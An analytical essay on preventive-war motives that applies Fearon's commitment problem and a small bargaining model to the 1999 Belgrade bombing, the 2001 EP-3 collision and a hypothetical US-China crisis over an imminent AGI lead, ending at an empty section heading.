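# Preventive-war motives in past US–China crises and in a crisis over an AGI lead

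## What a preventive-war motive is and how to recognise one

The United States and China avoided war in the crises of 1995–96, 1999 and 2001. One explanation is that they were arguing about sovereignty, apologies and the return of an aircrew, and neither government was acting to stop the other from gaining a lasting advantage. If that is right, those crises may be a poor guide to a crisis in which one side expects the other's artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave it permanently weaker.

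Five episodes supply most of the evidence:

- Korea, 1950: Chinese troops entered the Korean War against American-led forces that were advancing towards China's border.
- China's atomic bomb, 1963–64: American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, and did not.
- The Taiwan Strait, 1995–96: China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups.
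- Belgrade, 1999: American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese citizens.
- The EP-3 collision, 2001: a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days.

Americans and Chinese have fought each other only in Korea. The cases of Korea and the atomic bomb suggest that fear of a rival's future strength would not be new to US–China relations.

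AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to the definition in Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a stricter definition, which requires AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and they note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Whether or not governments agree on what counts as AGI, they would fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Such an advantage is usually expected to come from superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues describe how a modest lead might grow into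 one through what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. If the other side could never reverse the result, it would face lasting subordination.

### Prevention and preemption

A preventive war is a war that a state begins to stop an expected shift of power to a rival, when no attack by that rival is imminent. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". In a preemptive attack, by contrast, leaders believe that the other side is about to strike, and they want the advantage of the first blow. Levy adds that preemptors would rather have no war but think they have no choice, while preventers want a war soon because they expect a worse one, or a worse bargaining position, later. In the Carnegie Council interview *The Enduring False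 Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone describes leaders who worry about a conflict two or five years away.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to calm a crisis. A government that fears an imminent attack may relax if the other side's bombers return to their hangars, but that won't reassure a government worried about the other side's economy, reactor programme or research laboratories.

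A preventive motive is the wish to act now because one expects to be weaker later, and it can be present without leading to war. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* treats the motive as a link between a changing balance of power and war. Its strength depends on how fast leaders expect to decline, how far behind they expect to end up and how likely they think a later war is. A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy says he can think of no case in which the motive was enough by itself to cause a war, and his view is easier to defend. Germany in 1914 is the standard example of a state that feared a rival's growth, yet at the start of the July crisis its leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way against Serbia. Fear of Russia's rise made them willing to take a terrible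 risk, but other things also had to go wrong before war broke out.

### The commitment problem

Fear of decline doesn't explain a war on its own. Fighting harms both sides, so some division of what they dispute should leave both better off than a war would. A rising state has good reason to offer one because it wants to avoid war while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what prevents states from reaching such a bargain.

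His answer is the commitment problem. The bargain has to hold for years, but once the rising state has grown stronger it can demand more, and no court or police force can make it keep its word. The declining state can foresee this, so it puts little trust in the rising state's promise to keep the bargain. A bargain that both sides prefer to war may therefore fail even though neither has lied to the other or misjudged the other's strength.

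Fearon again uses 1914 as his example. Austria-Hungary feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint there, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Once stronger, Russia could have pushed a little harder each year, and Austria would have had to put up with it.

On this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. Fearon gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. He argues that if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. A government could similarly fear subordination to a rival's AGI without expecting the rival to attack.

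Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. In one version of his model, war destroys a fixed fraction of what is at stake. If it destroys a fifth, even very patient rivals fight only if the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough to make them fight. Powell found the same mechanism in preemptive attacks, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to strike first.

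A rising state can get around the problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an attempt to do this. For AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could make a promise of restraint believable even if it acquired a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that this depends on what the rival already believes. A rival that is very confident of American dominance and ill will would be hard to reassure, and might be reassured only with technical breakthroughs. Much less might be enough to keep a rival that is merely worried below the threshold for war.

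### A small model

A simplified version of Fearon's argument shows how the pieces fit together. Two states dispute something worth 1 a year, every year. Next year's benefits count for less than this year's by a discount factor d, so the whole stream is worth V = 1/(1 − d). The declining side wins a war now with probability p, and a war next year with probability q. The winner keeps the whole stake for good, and war costs the declining side c whoever wins. The declining side fights now if

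pV − c > 1 + d × max(0, qV − c)

The left side is the value of war now to the declining side, and the right side is the most it can get from peace. This year the rising state can concede at most everything in dispute, which is worth 1. From next year on, it will concede only what the declining side could get by fighting at its new odds, qV − c, or nothing if that is negative.

If d = 0.9, then V = 10. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, war now is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If power does not shift and q stays at 0.5, peace can give up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so some settlement is better than war. If q falls to 0.1, peace gives at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and no promise can make it better than war now.

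If the rising state in that last case offered to split the stake evenly for ever, the offer would be worth 5 to the declining side, which is more than war, and the rising state would also gain by avoiding the costs of fighting. But the declining side can already work out that, a year later, the rising state will need to leave it only 0.05 a year to keep it from fighting.

| Chance of winning later (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Most that peace can give | Outcome |
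|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.05 | Settlement possible |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | Settlement possible |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.15 | War |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.45 | War |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | War no longer pays |

When war is cheap, a small decline is enough: with c at 0.5, the tipping point comes when the chance of winning later drops to about 44 percent. Once c reaches 4, which is two-fifths of everything at stake, no decline is large enough. (The floor at zero does a lot of work in this result. Fearon's own inequality has no floor and suits low costs. With these numbers it would have the declining side fight at any cost below 31, about three times the value of the whole stake.)

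The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed two-fifths of the value of most things that governments argue about, which is the main reason to doubt that the model predicts war between the United States and China. But c measures losses relative to the value of the stake. A government that thought its independence was in question would value the stake more highly, so the same destruction would mean a smaller c. Much of the disagreement about an AGI crisis is about how small c could become for this reason.

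The model leaves out a lot, and most of the omissions make it overpredict war. It assumes that both states know the odds exactly, while real leaders are guessing about a decline that may never come. A declining state can also arm, find allies or repair its economy, and Levy expects less preventive war where those alternatives exist. Domestic politics can hold leaders back, since they face the consequences of a war they start but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors. The model also assumes that the shift in power is permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and Levy regards that expectation as the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

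Other omissions have the opposite effect. People tend to take bigger risks when they face losses, and a government in decline expects losses. It might also choose a limited strike on one facility, at a much lower cost than c, if it thought the target could not rebuild quickly. Such a strike can still grow into a full war if the other side retaliates.

The model also assumes that war does a state the same harm however strong its opponent is. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub assumes instead that fighting a weak state does less harm than fighting a strong one. A small shift in power can then be enough to cause war between a strong state and a weak one, while rivals of nearly equal power fight only over large shifts. Schub considers this good news for the United States and China, but whether it remains so depends on how large a shift AGI would bring.

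### Four signs of a preventive motive

Motives have to be inferred, and most crises contain several. Four signs give a reader of the record something to look for:

1. Leaders speak of the future balance of power, and the incident at hand takes second place.
2. No apology, payment or release of people could meet the demand.
3. The target of the action is the source of the rival's growth.
4. The argument for acting is "now rather than later".

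Leaders' talk about the future balance of power is one sign of a preventive motive, because under Levy's definition power is the primary issue and the particular dispute is secondary. Public talk is weak evidence, though. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi bomb as a main justification for the wars of 1991 and 2003, but this may not have been their reason for fighting. Governments can also hide the motive. In Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that it would be blamed. Minutes and private letters are therefore better evidence than speeches, and public silence does little to show that the motive was absent.

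A preventive motive can be distinguished from a dispute over face by asking whether an apology could settle the matter. Face is the public standing and dignity that leaders defend by demanding or refusing an apology. An apology or the return of a crew is complete on the day it happens, so the commitment problem hardly arises, because neither side has to trust the other's conduct five years later. A preventive demand concerns those later years, and only a concession that changes future strength can meet it. The test can mislead, because some disputes over territory or ideology are just as hard to settle with an apology but have nothing to do with a shift in power.

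Silverstone writes in Military Strategy Magazine that the appeal of preventive war lies in the hope of physically destroying the capabilities that make the future look dangerous. Israel's attacks on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 fit this description. In a current example, Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* called for the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI. Because CNAS is a Washington think tank, its report is evidence that the idea is being discussed, but not that the government has adopted it. Territory is harder to classify than a reactor or a data centre, because a state may want land both for its own sake and for the military power that comes with it. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example.

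"Now rather than later" implies a closing window, after which a state expects that it can no longer get what it wants by force. Preemptors are in a hurry too, but the kind of deadline they face helps to tell the two motives apart. For Japan in 1904, the deadline was the completion of Russia's railway across Siberia. German generals in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer beat Russia and France together. Deadlines like these point to prevention, while a report that the enemy is fuelling its missiles points to preemption.

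One sign alone usually has a simpler explanation than a preventive-war motive, but all four together are hard to explain any other way.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases that ended in a given way, such as war. The crises of 1995–96, 1999 and 2001 form a reference class of three, and none ended in war, so the base rate of war is zero.

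A base rate for war can mislead when a new crisis involves a different motive from past ones. Suppose that of a hundred crises between strong states, ninety involve no preventive motive and one of those leads to war, while ten involve a preventive motive and three of those lead to war. The base rate for all hundred is 4 percent. A forecaster who had seen only the ninety would estimate about 1 percent, but the better estimate for a new crisis with a preventive motive would be 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but a forecaster who relied on the three peaceful US–China crises could make the same error if none of them involved a preventive motive.

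Three cases are also too few to rule out a substantial risk of preventive conflict. Schub's model of pairs of states that could expect a shift in power puts the probability of preventive conflict at about 16 percent for a pair near parity. If each of the three crises had carried that risk, there would still have been about a 59 percent chance of all three ending peacefully.

The difference in motive might not matter. Nuclear weapons or trade may have kept the peace in those years, and either might do so again whatever leaders feared. Burdette and Demelash, who looked specifically at preventive pressures over AGI, judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also thought that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. No past case closely matches either situation, because no nuclear power has yet faced a rival it believed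 was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. Any forecast has to draw on cases that differ in some respect, and a forecaster who relies on the crises of 1999 and 2001 assumes that the difference in motive can safely be ignored.

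## The case that the 1999 and 2001 crises were about apology, sovereignty and crews

The Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision killed Chinese citizens. China wanted the United States to apologise for both, and much of the diplomacy concerned the exact wording. If either government was also trying to stop the other from growing stronger, some of its demands should have been about that strength. The natural test is therefore to examine what each side asked for, refused and finally accepted.

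### The Belgrade bombing

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, American aircraft dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a report for the US Congress, puts the number of wounded at 27, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, puts it at 21. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office. Their map and databases still showed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996.

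China's leaders did not believe this. The Chinese scholar Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, reports that they thought "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had planned the attack. They met within hours of the bombing and decided to set conditions. On 10 May the foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, presented four demands to the American ambassador:

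- an open and official apology
- a complete investigation
- prompt publication of the results
- severe punishment of those responsible

China later added a demand for compensation.

China's four demands did not include an end to NATO's air campaign, although it had voted at the United Nations in March for an immediate halt. China had serious reasons to want the campaign stopped. Dumbaugh explains that Chinese press accounts compared Kosovo's wish for independence with similar movements in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and Wu adds that China worried about one day facing such an attack itself. China kept opposing the campaign but did not make a settlement of the embassy affair depend on ending it. It also did not ask for limits on American forces or alliances.

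Washington apologised early, but not in a way that satisfied Beijing. The ambassador, James Sasser, apologised on the first day. The defense secretary and the director of the CIA then said they "deeply regret" the loss of life. Wu says this fell short because the Chinese word for an apology implies accepting responsibility. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright offered "sincere apologies" in a letter of 8 May, but in the same letter she defended the air campaign and said it would continue. USINFO published the letter under the title *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*. In a Carnegie Endowment chapter quoted by Wu, Kurt Campbell and Richard Weitz thought White House policy makers had probably underestimated how intensely China would react.

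In the meantime China put pressure on Washington by suspending high-level military contacts, arms control and non-proliferation talks, and the two countries' human rights dialogue. Tens of thousands of people protested outside American and other NATO missions in Beijing and five other cities. Protesters trapped Sasser in his embassy for several days, and a fire badly damaged the consul-general's residence in Chengdu. The Chinese government had allowed the protests and provided transport for students, partly to keep them from marching through the streets and attracting laid-off workers with grievances of their own. According to Wu, the protests grew larger than the government had expected, and it began to rein them in.

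Wu dates the turning point to 10 May, when President Clinton said publicly, "I apologize, I regret this." Chinese media reported the American apologies the next day. On 14 May President Jiang Zemin took a call from Clinton, after refusing earlier ones.

The two governments agreed on compensation but never on what had happened. An American envoy presented the results of the investigation in Beijing in June, and China rejected the explanation. In April 2000 the CIA reportedly fired one officer and reprimanded six managers, and China again demanded punishment. The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and wounded, which it called a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. In December 1999 it agreed to seek a further $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage that protesters had done to American missions.

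Some people at the time expected China to seek more than this from the crisis. An American statement from the weeks after the bombing, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, warned that anyone hoping for concessions on trade, human rights, Tibet or non-proliferation was "dangerously mistaken". Even these suspected aims had little to do with stopping the growth of American power.

### The EP-3 collision

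The collision of 1 April 2001 followed months of friction over American surveillance. Wu reports that from the second half of 2000, American planes flew four or five missions a week about fifty miles off China's coast. Chinese officers had complained in May 2000 that the flights came too close. In December Chinese pilots began to intercept them more aggressively, and the United States protested twice.

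A Chinese F-8 fighter and a US Navy EP-3 then collided about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed, and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3 dropped at least 5,000 feet before its crew regained control and landed at a Chinese military airfield on Hainan. China detained all 24 crew members for 11 days.

Each government blamed the other's pilot. China said the EP-3 had suddenly turned into the fighter, while American officials said the EP-3 had been flying straight and level on autopilot. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) concluded that Wang had apparently made a fatal error during a close pass meant to impress or intimidate the Americans.

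The two countries also had a legal dispute that would have existed without the accident. The United States held that any country's aircraft may fly anywhere more than 12 nautical miles from another country's coast. China replied that the collision had happened above its exclusive economic zone, an area of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls natural resources, and that the American flight had threatened its security. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said China had no right to board the plane on the runway, while China said it had every right to investigate.

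In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), a State Department official recalls that Washington's first priority was to learn the crew's condition and seek their early release. When China was slow to grant access to the crew, President Bush publicly demanded the return of both crew and aircraft, and three American destroyers stayed near Hainan. Jiang answered on 3 April that the United States must accept full responsibility, apologise and stop its surveillance flights along the Chinese coast. A White House spokesman replied that "the United States did nothing wrong", according to USINFO's *White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001* (2001).

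Both governments were already looking for a way to end the crisis. On 3 April the White House withdrew the destroyers, turned down a proposal to send an aircraft carrier group and put the State Department in charge. China's leaders separated their demands. In Wu's translation, their formula for the crew was "you apologize, we release the crew members". They would deal with the aircraft next, then surveillance and compensation.

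The two sides then negotiated for several days over an American letter. Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, counts eleven rounds of talks and six drafts. In the first draft the Americans expressed "concern" about the lost pilot. In the second they offered regret but said they could not apologise for an accident. The fourth included a deadline of 7 May for the aircraft's removal, and China sent it back. The fifth had no deadline and included the words "very sorry". Tang's memoir is openly partisan and presents the story as a Chinese victory, but Wu describes the same movement from "regret" to "sorry" to "very sorry".

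The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, delivered the final version on 11 April. In *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001), he said "very sorry" twice, once to the Chinese people and Wang's family for their loss, and once because the plane had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the collision or accept blame for it. He also acknowledged that China intended to raise the surveillance flights at a meeting the following week.

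The negotiators had agreed on the wording only in English, which left China free to publish its own translation, as an American diplomat explained to the Los Angeles Times (2001). The added "very" gave Beijing a phrase it could translate as an apology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*. Tang quotes a Chinese expression that can mean either "deep regret" or "deep apology", and he calls the document a letter of apology. Secretary of State Colin Powell had said on 8 April that American expressions of sorrow "can't be seen as an apology, accepting responsibility". So each government could tell its public that it had held firm. The two countries still tell very different stories about the incident, according to CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026).

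The crew flew out on 12 April, but the aircraft stayed until July. American surveillance flights resumed on 7 May, and China then announced that it would not let the EP-3 fly home, although the Pentagon thought technicians could repair it on the spot. The technicians took it apart instead, and a Russian cargo plane carried the fuselage away on 3 July. By then China had held the aircraft for three months, so sending it back in pieces probably brought little further military benefit, and face is a better explanation for the refusal to let it fly. China also billed the United States about $1 million and refused its offer of $34,567.

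### Applying the four signs

The demands and their outcomes are easiest to compare side by side.

| Crisis | Who asked | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | China | Public apology | Clinton apologised |
| Belgrade | China | Investigation and published results | China rejected the American explanation |
| Belgrade | China | Severe punishment | The CIA fired one officer and reprimanded six managers; China was not satisfied |
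| Belgrade | China | Compensation | The United States agreed to $32.5 million in total |
| Belgrade | United States | Payment for damaged missions | China agreed to $2.87 million |
| EP-3 | United States | Return of the crew | China released them after 11 days |
| EP-3 | United States | Return of the aircraft | It came back in pieces in July |
| EP-3 | China | Apology | The United States said "very sorry" twice |
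| EP-3 | China | Full responsibility | The United States refused |
| EP-3 | China | End to surveillance flights | The United States refused |
| EP-3 | China | About $1 million | China refused an offer of $34,567 |

Ten of these eleven demands concern the incident itself and could have been met by an apology, a payment, a punishment or the return of people and property. The exception is the demand to end surveillance. If Washington had agreed to it, it would have known less about Chinese forces in every later year, just as those forces were modernising. The Congressional Research Service describes one school of thought in which Beijing's real aim was to push the American military presence in Asia back from its coast, and the collision gave it an opportunity.

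China's bargaining is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The 24 detained Americans were probably the best leverage over surveillance that China would ever have, and it released them in return for only a letter. Tang repeated the demand as he accepted the letter, according to a report published by Sina, but he had already agreed to release the crew. China may have judged that the United States would never give way, but it still preferred a quick settlement to a long dispute over the one issue with lasting military consequences.

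Leaders did talk about the balance of power, mostly in 1999. At a rally on 13 May that year, Jiang called on peace-loving countries to oppose "hegemonism and power politics", which in Chinese official language usually means American dominance. This is weak evidence, since he was speaking to an angry public about an attack that had killed three of its citizens. Tang's recollection of 2001 is more interesting because it describes what he thought in private. He recalls a sleepless flight home during which he worried that Bush saw China as a "strategic competitor". But the stakes that he names are sovereignty, territorial integrity and national dignity, and his worry was that American policy would become more hostile. He does not mention a fear that the United States was about to become much stronger. (He was writing eight years later, with his own reputation to protect.)

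Neither government attacked a source of the other's growth. China suspended talks and detained a crew, and the United States moved three ships and then moved them back. Even if someone bombed the embassy on purpose, as China's leaders believed, the motive that Chinese state newspapers alleged was to punish China for opposing the war over Kosovo, and destroying an embassy in Belgrade would not have slowed China's rise. The EP-3 comes closer to a strategic target, because by inspecting it China could learn what the Americans were able to intercept and prepare countermeasures. But China got the plane by chance, and Wu reports that China's leaders themselves concluded that the collision was an accident.

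The argument for acting now rather than later is missing too. The closest thing to a deadline in 2001 was Easter, because many Americans wanted the crew home by then. China had good reason to expect that it would be stronger later, which gave it a reason to settle. Deng Xiaoping had told his generals in 1985 to wait at least 20 years, until a richer China could afford better forces.

By the same logic, a preventive motive was more likely in Washington, which stood to lose relative power as China grew. Wu writes that Bush's Pentagon was planning a major change of strategy with China as its main target. Yet during the 2001 crisis, the administration asked for the return of its crew and plane.

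The four signs strongly support the apology-and-crews view. They also suggest that the two crises offer little evidence about how a more dangerous one would end. Wu describes what the political scientist Patrick James called a "near crisis", in which governments see a threat to basic values and have limited time to respond but do not think war has become more likely. Belgrade fits this description well. The EP-3 case fits it a little less well because of the destroyers, although both sides soon backed away from military pressure.

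### China's 1999 debate on American power

The best objection is that a government's demands can be poor evidence of what it fears. A government that fears a rival's long-term power may still ask for an apology, because it might get one. There is good evidence that many Chinese officials feared American power in 1999.

*China Reconsiders Its National Security* (Finkelstein, 2000) reconstructs an unusually open debate, which ran from March until at least September 1999, about whether Deng had been right that "peace and development" were the world's main trend. Mao had held that the era was one of "war and revolution", which justified keeping the country ready for a major war. Deng's more hopeful view justified opening the economy and putting military modernisation last among his priorities, so much of Chinese policy would be open to question if that view no longer held.

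The war over Kosovo started the debate, and China's top leaders took it up after the embassy bombing. Soon afterward, Jiang reportedly asked the Communist Party's Central Committee whether Deng's assessment was still valid. Officials then asked Chinese security specialists whether China's position had worsened, whether Kosovo was the start of a trend in American intervention, and how China should deal with the United States. At one point the main question in government analyses was whether a confrontation with the United States was inevitable.

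The pessimists pointed to stronger American alliances, repeated interventions and plans for missile defence, which might let Washington act with impunity even against a nuclear-armed country. The optimists replied that China, unlike Serbia, had nuclear weapons and close economic ties with the United States, and that America's allies would not support an attack on it.

By September the leadership had settled on a compromise known as the "Three No Changes and Three New Changes". They judged that peace and development remained the trend, economic globalisation was still advancing and international tensions were still easing, but that power politics and military intervention were on the rise and the gap between rich and poor countries was growing. Chinese analysts dropped their long-standing assumption that American power was in slow decline, and expected the United States to remain the only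 superpower for at least another 15 to 20 years. The argument that war with the United States was imminent or unavoidable gained little support.

Military funding rose after the bombing, though it is difficult to say how much of the increase was due to it. Finkelstein cites observers who put a one-time payment to the military in the summer of 1999 at about $1.2 billion. The announced defence budget for 2000 rose by 12.7 percent, in line with recent years. Finkelstein expected faster growth after that, but there were other reasons for it, such as the military's need for new income after Jiang ordered it in 1998 to give up its businesses. Wu dates the acceleration of programmes aimed at Taiwan to the American carrier deployment of 1996.

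The timing suggests that the fear mostly did not shape what China asked for during the crises. China's leaders set their first conditions on the morning after the bombing, before the official debate had begun. They agreed on compensation for the victims on 30 July, while specialists were still arguing about whether a confrontation was coming. The 2001 crisis is stronger evidence, because the gloomier assessment was official policy by then. If that assessment had driven the bargaining, China should have held out for an end to surveillance. Instead, by Wu's account, China cut its conditions for releasing the crew from three to one.

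The fear probably affected how angry China was. Many of the worries raised in the debate were older than the bombing, and they made it easier to believe that the Americans had hit the embassy on purpose. According to Wu, that belief was the main force behind the Chinese reaction. It helps explain why early expressions of regret seemed inadequate and why China rejected the results of the American investigation. Fear of American power thus made an apology harder to accept, but China still wanted one.

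This fear was also mostly different from the one that leads to preventive war. Chinese analysts had concluded that the United States would stay ahead for longer than they had hoped, which gave China a reason to build up its strength and wait rather than fight before it lost the chance. Missile defence is the main exception, since a working system could have permanently weakened China's nuclear deterrent. China responded by opposing it together with Russia and putting more effort into its own defence, the kinds of alternatives that Levy expects to make preventive war less likely.

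The debate therefore weakens the version of the apology-and-crews view in which neither side was thinking about long-term power. It is consistent with the narrower claim that China's leaders could worry about American power and still settle both incidents, because no settlement of either would have changed the balance of power much.

### The balloon and the Chinese ship

The 2023 balloon incident also lacked a clear preventive motive. A Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Washington called it a surveillance balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and expressed regret. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing until June. The dispute was about airspace and spying, as in 2001, but this time the aircraft was Chinese. Washington restricted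 exports to six Chinese organisations that it linked to the balloon programme, but this was a small measure against one kind of surveillance.

The other incident could have been far more serious. In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after officials found that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). The account comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war".

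If there was a preventive motive here, it concerned whichever country was supposed to receive the parts. Nobody was trying to slow China's own rise. American forces might still have boarded a Chinese ship during a war because they were wrong about its cargo, and a government could have fought back even if it correctly saw no preventive motive in the operation.

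## The case that a crisis over an imminent AGI lead would be different

In 2001 the United States could say "very sorry" and China could release the crew, because neither step made either country weaker in later years. Several writers on AI policy think a crisis over an imminent AGI lead would offer no such easy exchange. The state that was behind would worry mainly about its rival's future power, and the incident that set off the crisis would matter much less. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

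1. AGI or superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The rival would see this coming.
3. The rival would expect lasting subordination.
4. The rival could not trust any promise by the leader about how it would use its advantage.
5. So the rival might prefer to attack or sabotage the leader's AI programme before it crossed the threshold.

Few writers defend all of this without reservation. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the premises from Americans who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They don't argue for the premises, but ask what else would follow if they were true.

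### What each premise changes in the model

In the small model of preventive war, the declining side fights if pV − c is greater than 1 + d × max(0, qV − c). Each step of the argument changes part of this inequality.

| Step | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | q, the chance of winning a later war, falls almost to zero |
| The rival sees it coming | The rival can compare p with q while p is still high |
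| Lasting subordination | The stake is worth more, so c shrinks relative to it |
| No promise to trust | From next year the leader concedes only what the rival could win by fighting, which is nothing |
| Early attack or sabotage | A limited attack may have a much lower c than a war |

The change in the stake has the largest effect. Suppose an ordinary dispute has a total value of 10 and a war over it would cost 8. With p at 0.5, war now is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and no decline in q could make it attractive. Now suppose a government values its independence ten times as highly. If we rescale so that independence is worth 10, the same destruction costs only 0.8. War now is then worth 4.2, while peace is worth at most 1 if q has fallen to zero.

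A weakness of this example is that a state destroyed in a nuclear war also loses its independence. In that case c grows along with the stake, and war looks as bad as before. The argument is therefore much stronger for a limited attack than for an all-out war, and most people who make it have limited attacks in mind.

### A decisive lead that the rival can see

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to jump very fast, or other states could keep up with projects of their own. The jump would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy American cities is hard to dominate. Rendall and colleagues list some ways AI might do this, such as finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or making a missile defence that nothing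 gets through. Fearon, whose account of the commitment problem underlies much of this argument, replies in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could defeat such methods.

The speed of the jump also affects whether the rival sees it coming, which puts the first two premises in tension. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if AI improved too fast, China might not notice in time, but if it improved too slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage. He thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. China's window for preventive action would still be short; German generals in 1914 thought they had about three years before theirs closed.

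The rival would probably know that something was happening. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be too large to hide, because it would show up in energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Delaney adds that American companies probably can't keep Chinese intelligence from following their technical progress.

Understanding what the progress meant would be harder. Delaney notes that espionage can reveal what a laboratory is doing today but not how an unprecedented technology will change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues write that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree widely about who is ahead. According to CNAS, AGI might also arrive without a distinct moment that outsiders could observe.

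This uncertainty could make an attack less likely, because no particular day would seem like the last chance. But it could also lead a frightened government to act early, for fear of missing its last chance. The model cannot show which effect would be stronger, because it assumes that both sides know the odds.

### Why a promise might not be enough

Delaney thinks China would fear near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party loses power entirely or China ceases to be a great power. He thinks China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty, because the United States has at times pursued regime change against governments it saw as threatening its core interests. An American promise would have to hold even after the United States had gained an advantage large enough to ignore international pressure.

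Some Americans have made it harder to reassure China. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. Amodei does not speak for the American government, but a Chinese official could reasonably take "eternal" to mean that China would never catch up.

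Delaney distinguishes being able to defeat any rival from being able to do so with almost no loss or risk. Even a dominant United States might decide that overthrowing China's government was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources or the risk from Chinese missiles that survived. That may well be true, but China would still be subordinate in roughly the usual sense, because its future would depend on an American calculation that could change.

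The more interesting reply is that AI might help solve the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could let countries make binding commitments. In Delaney's example, the United States could write into the rules governing its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a system without this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would bind itself so tightly. Before the threshold, while it still had other options, China would also need a way to check that the rules were real and that the systems followed them.

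### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

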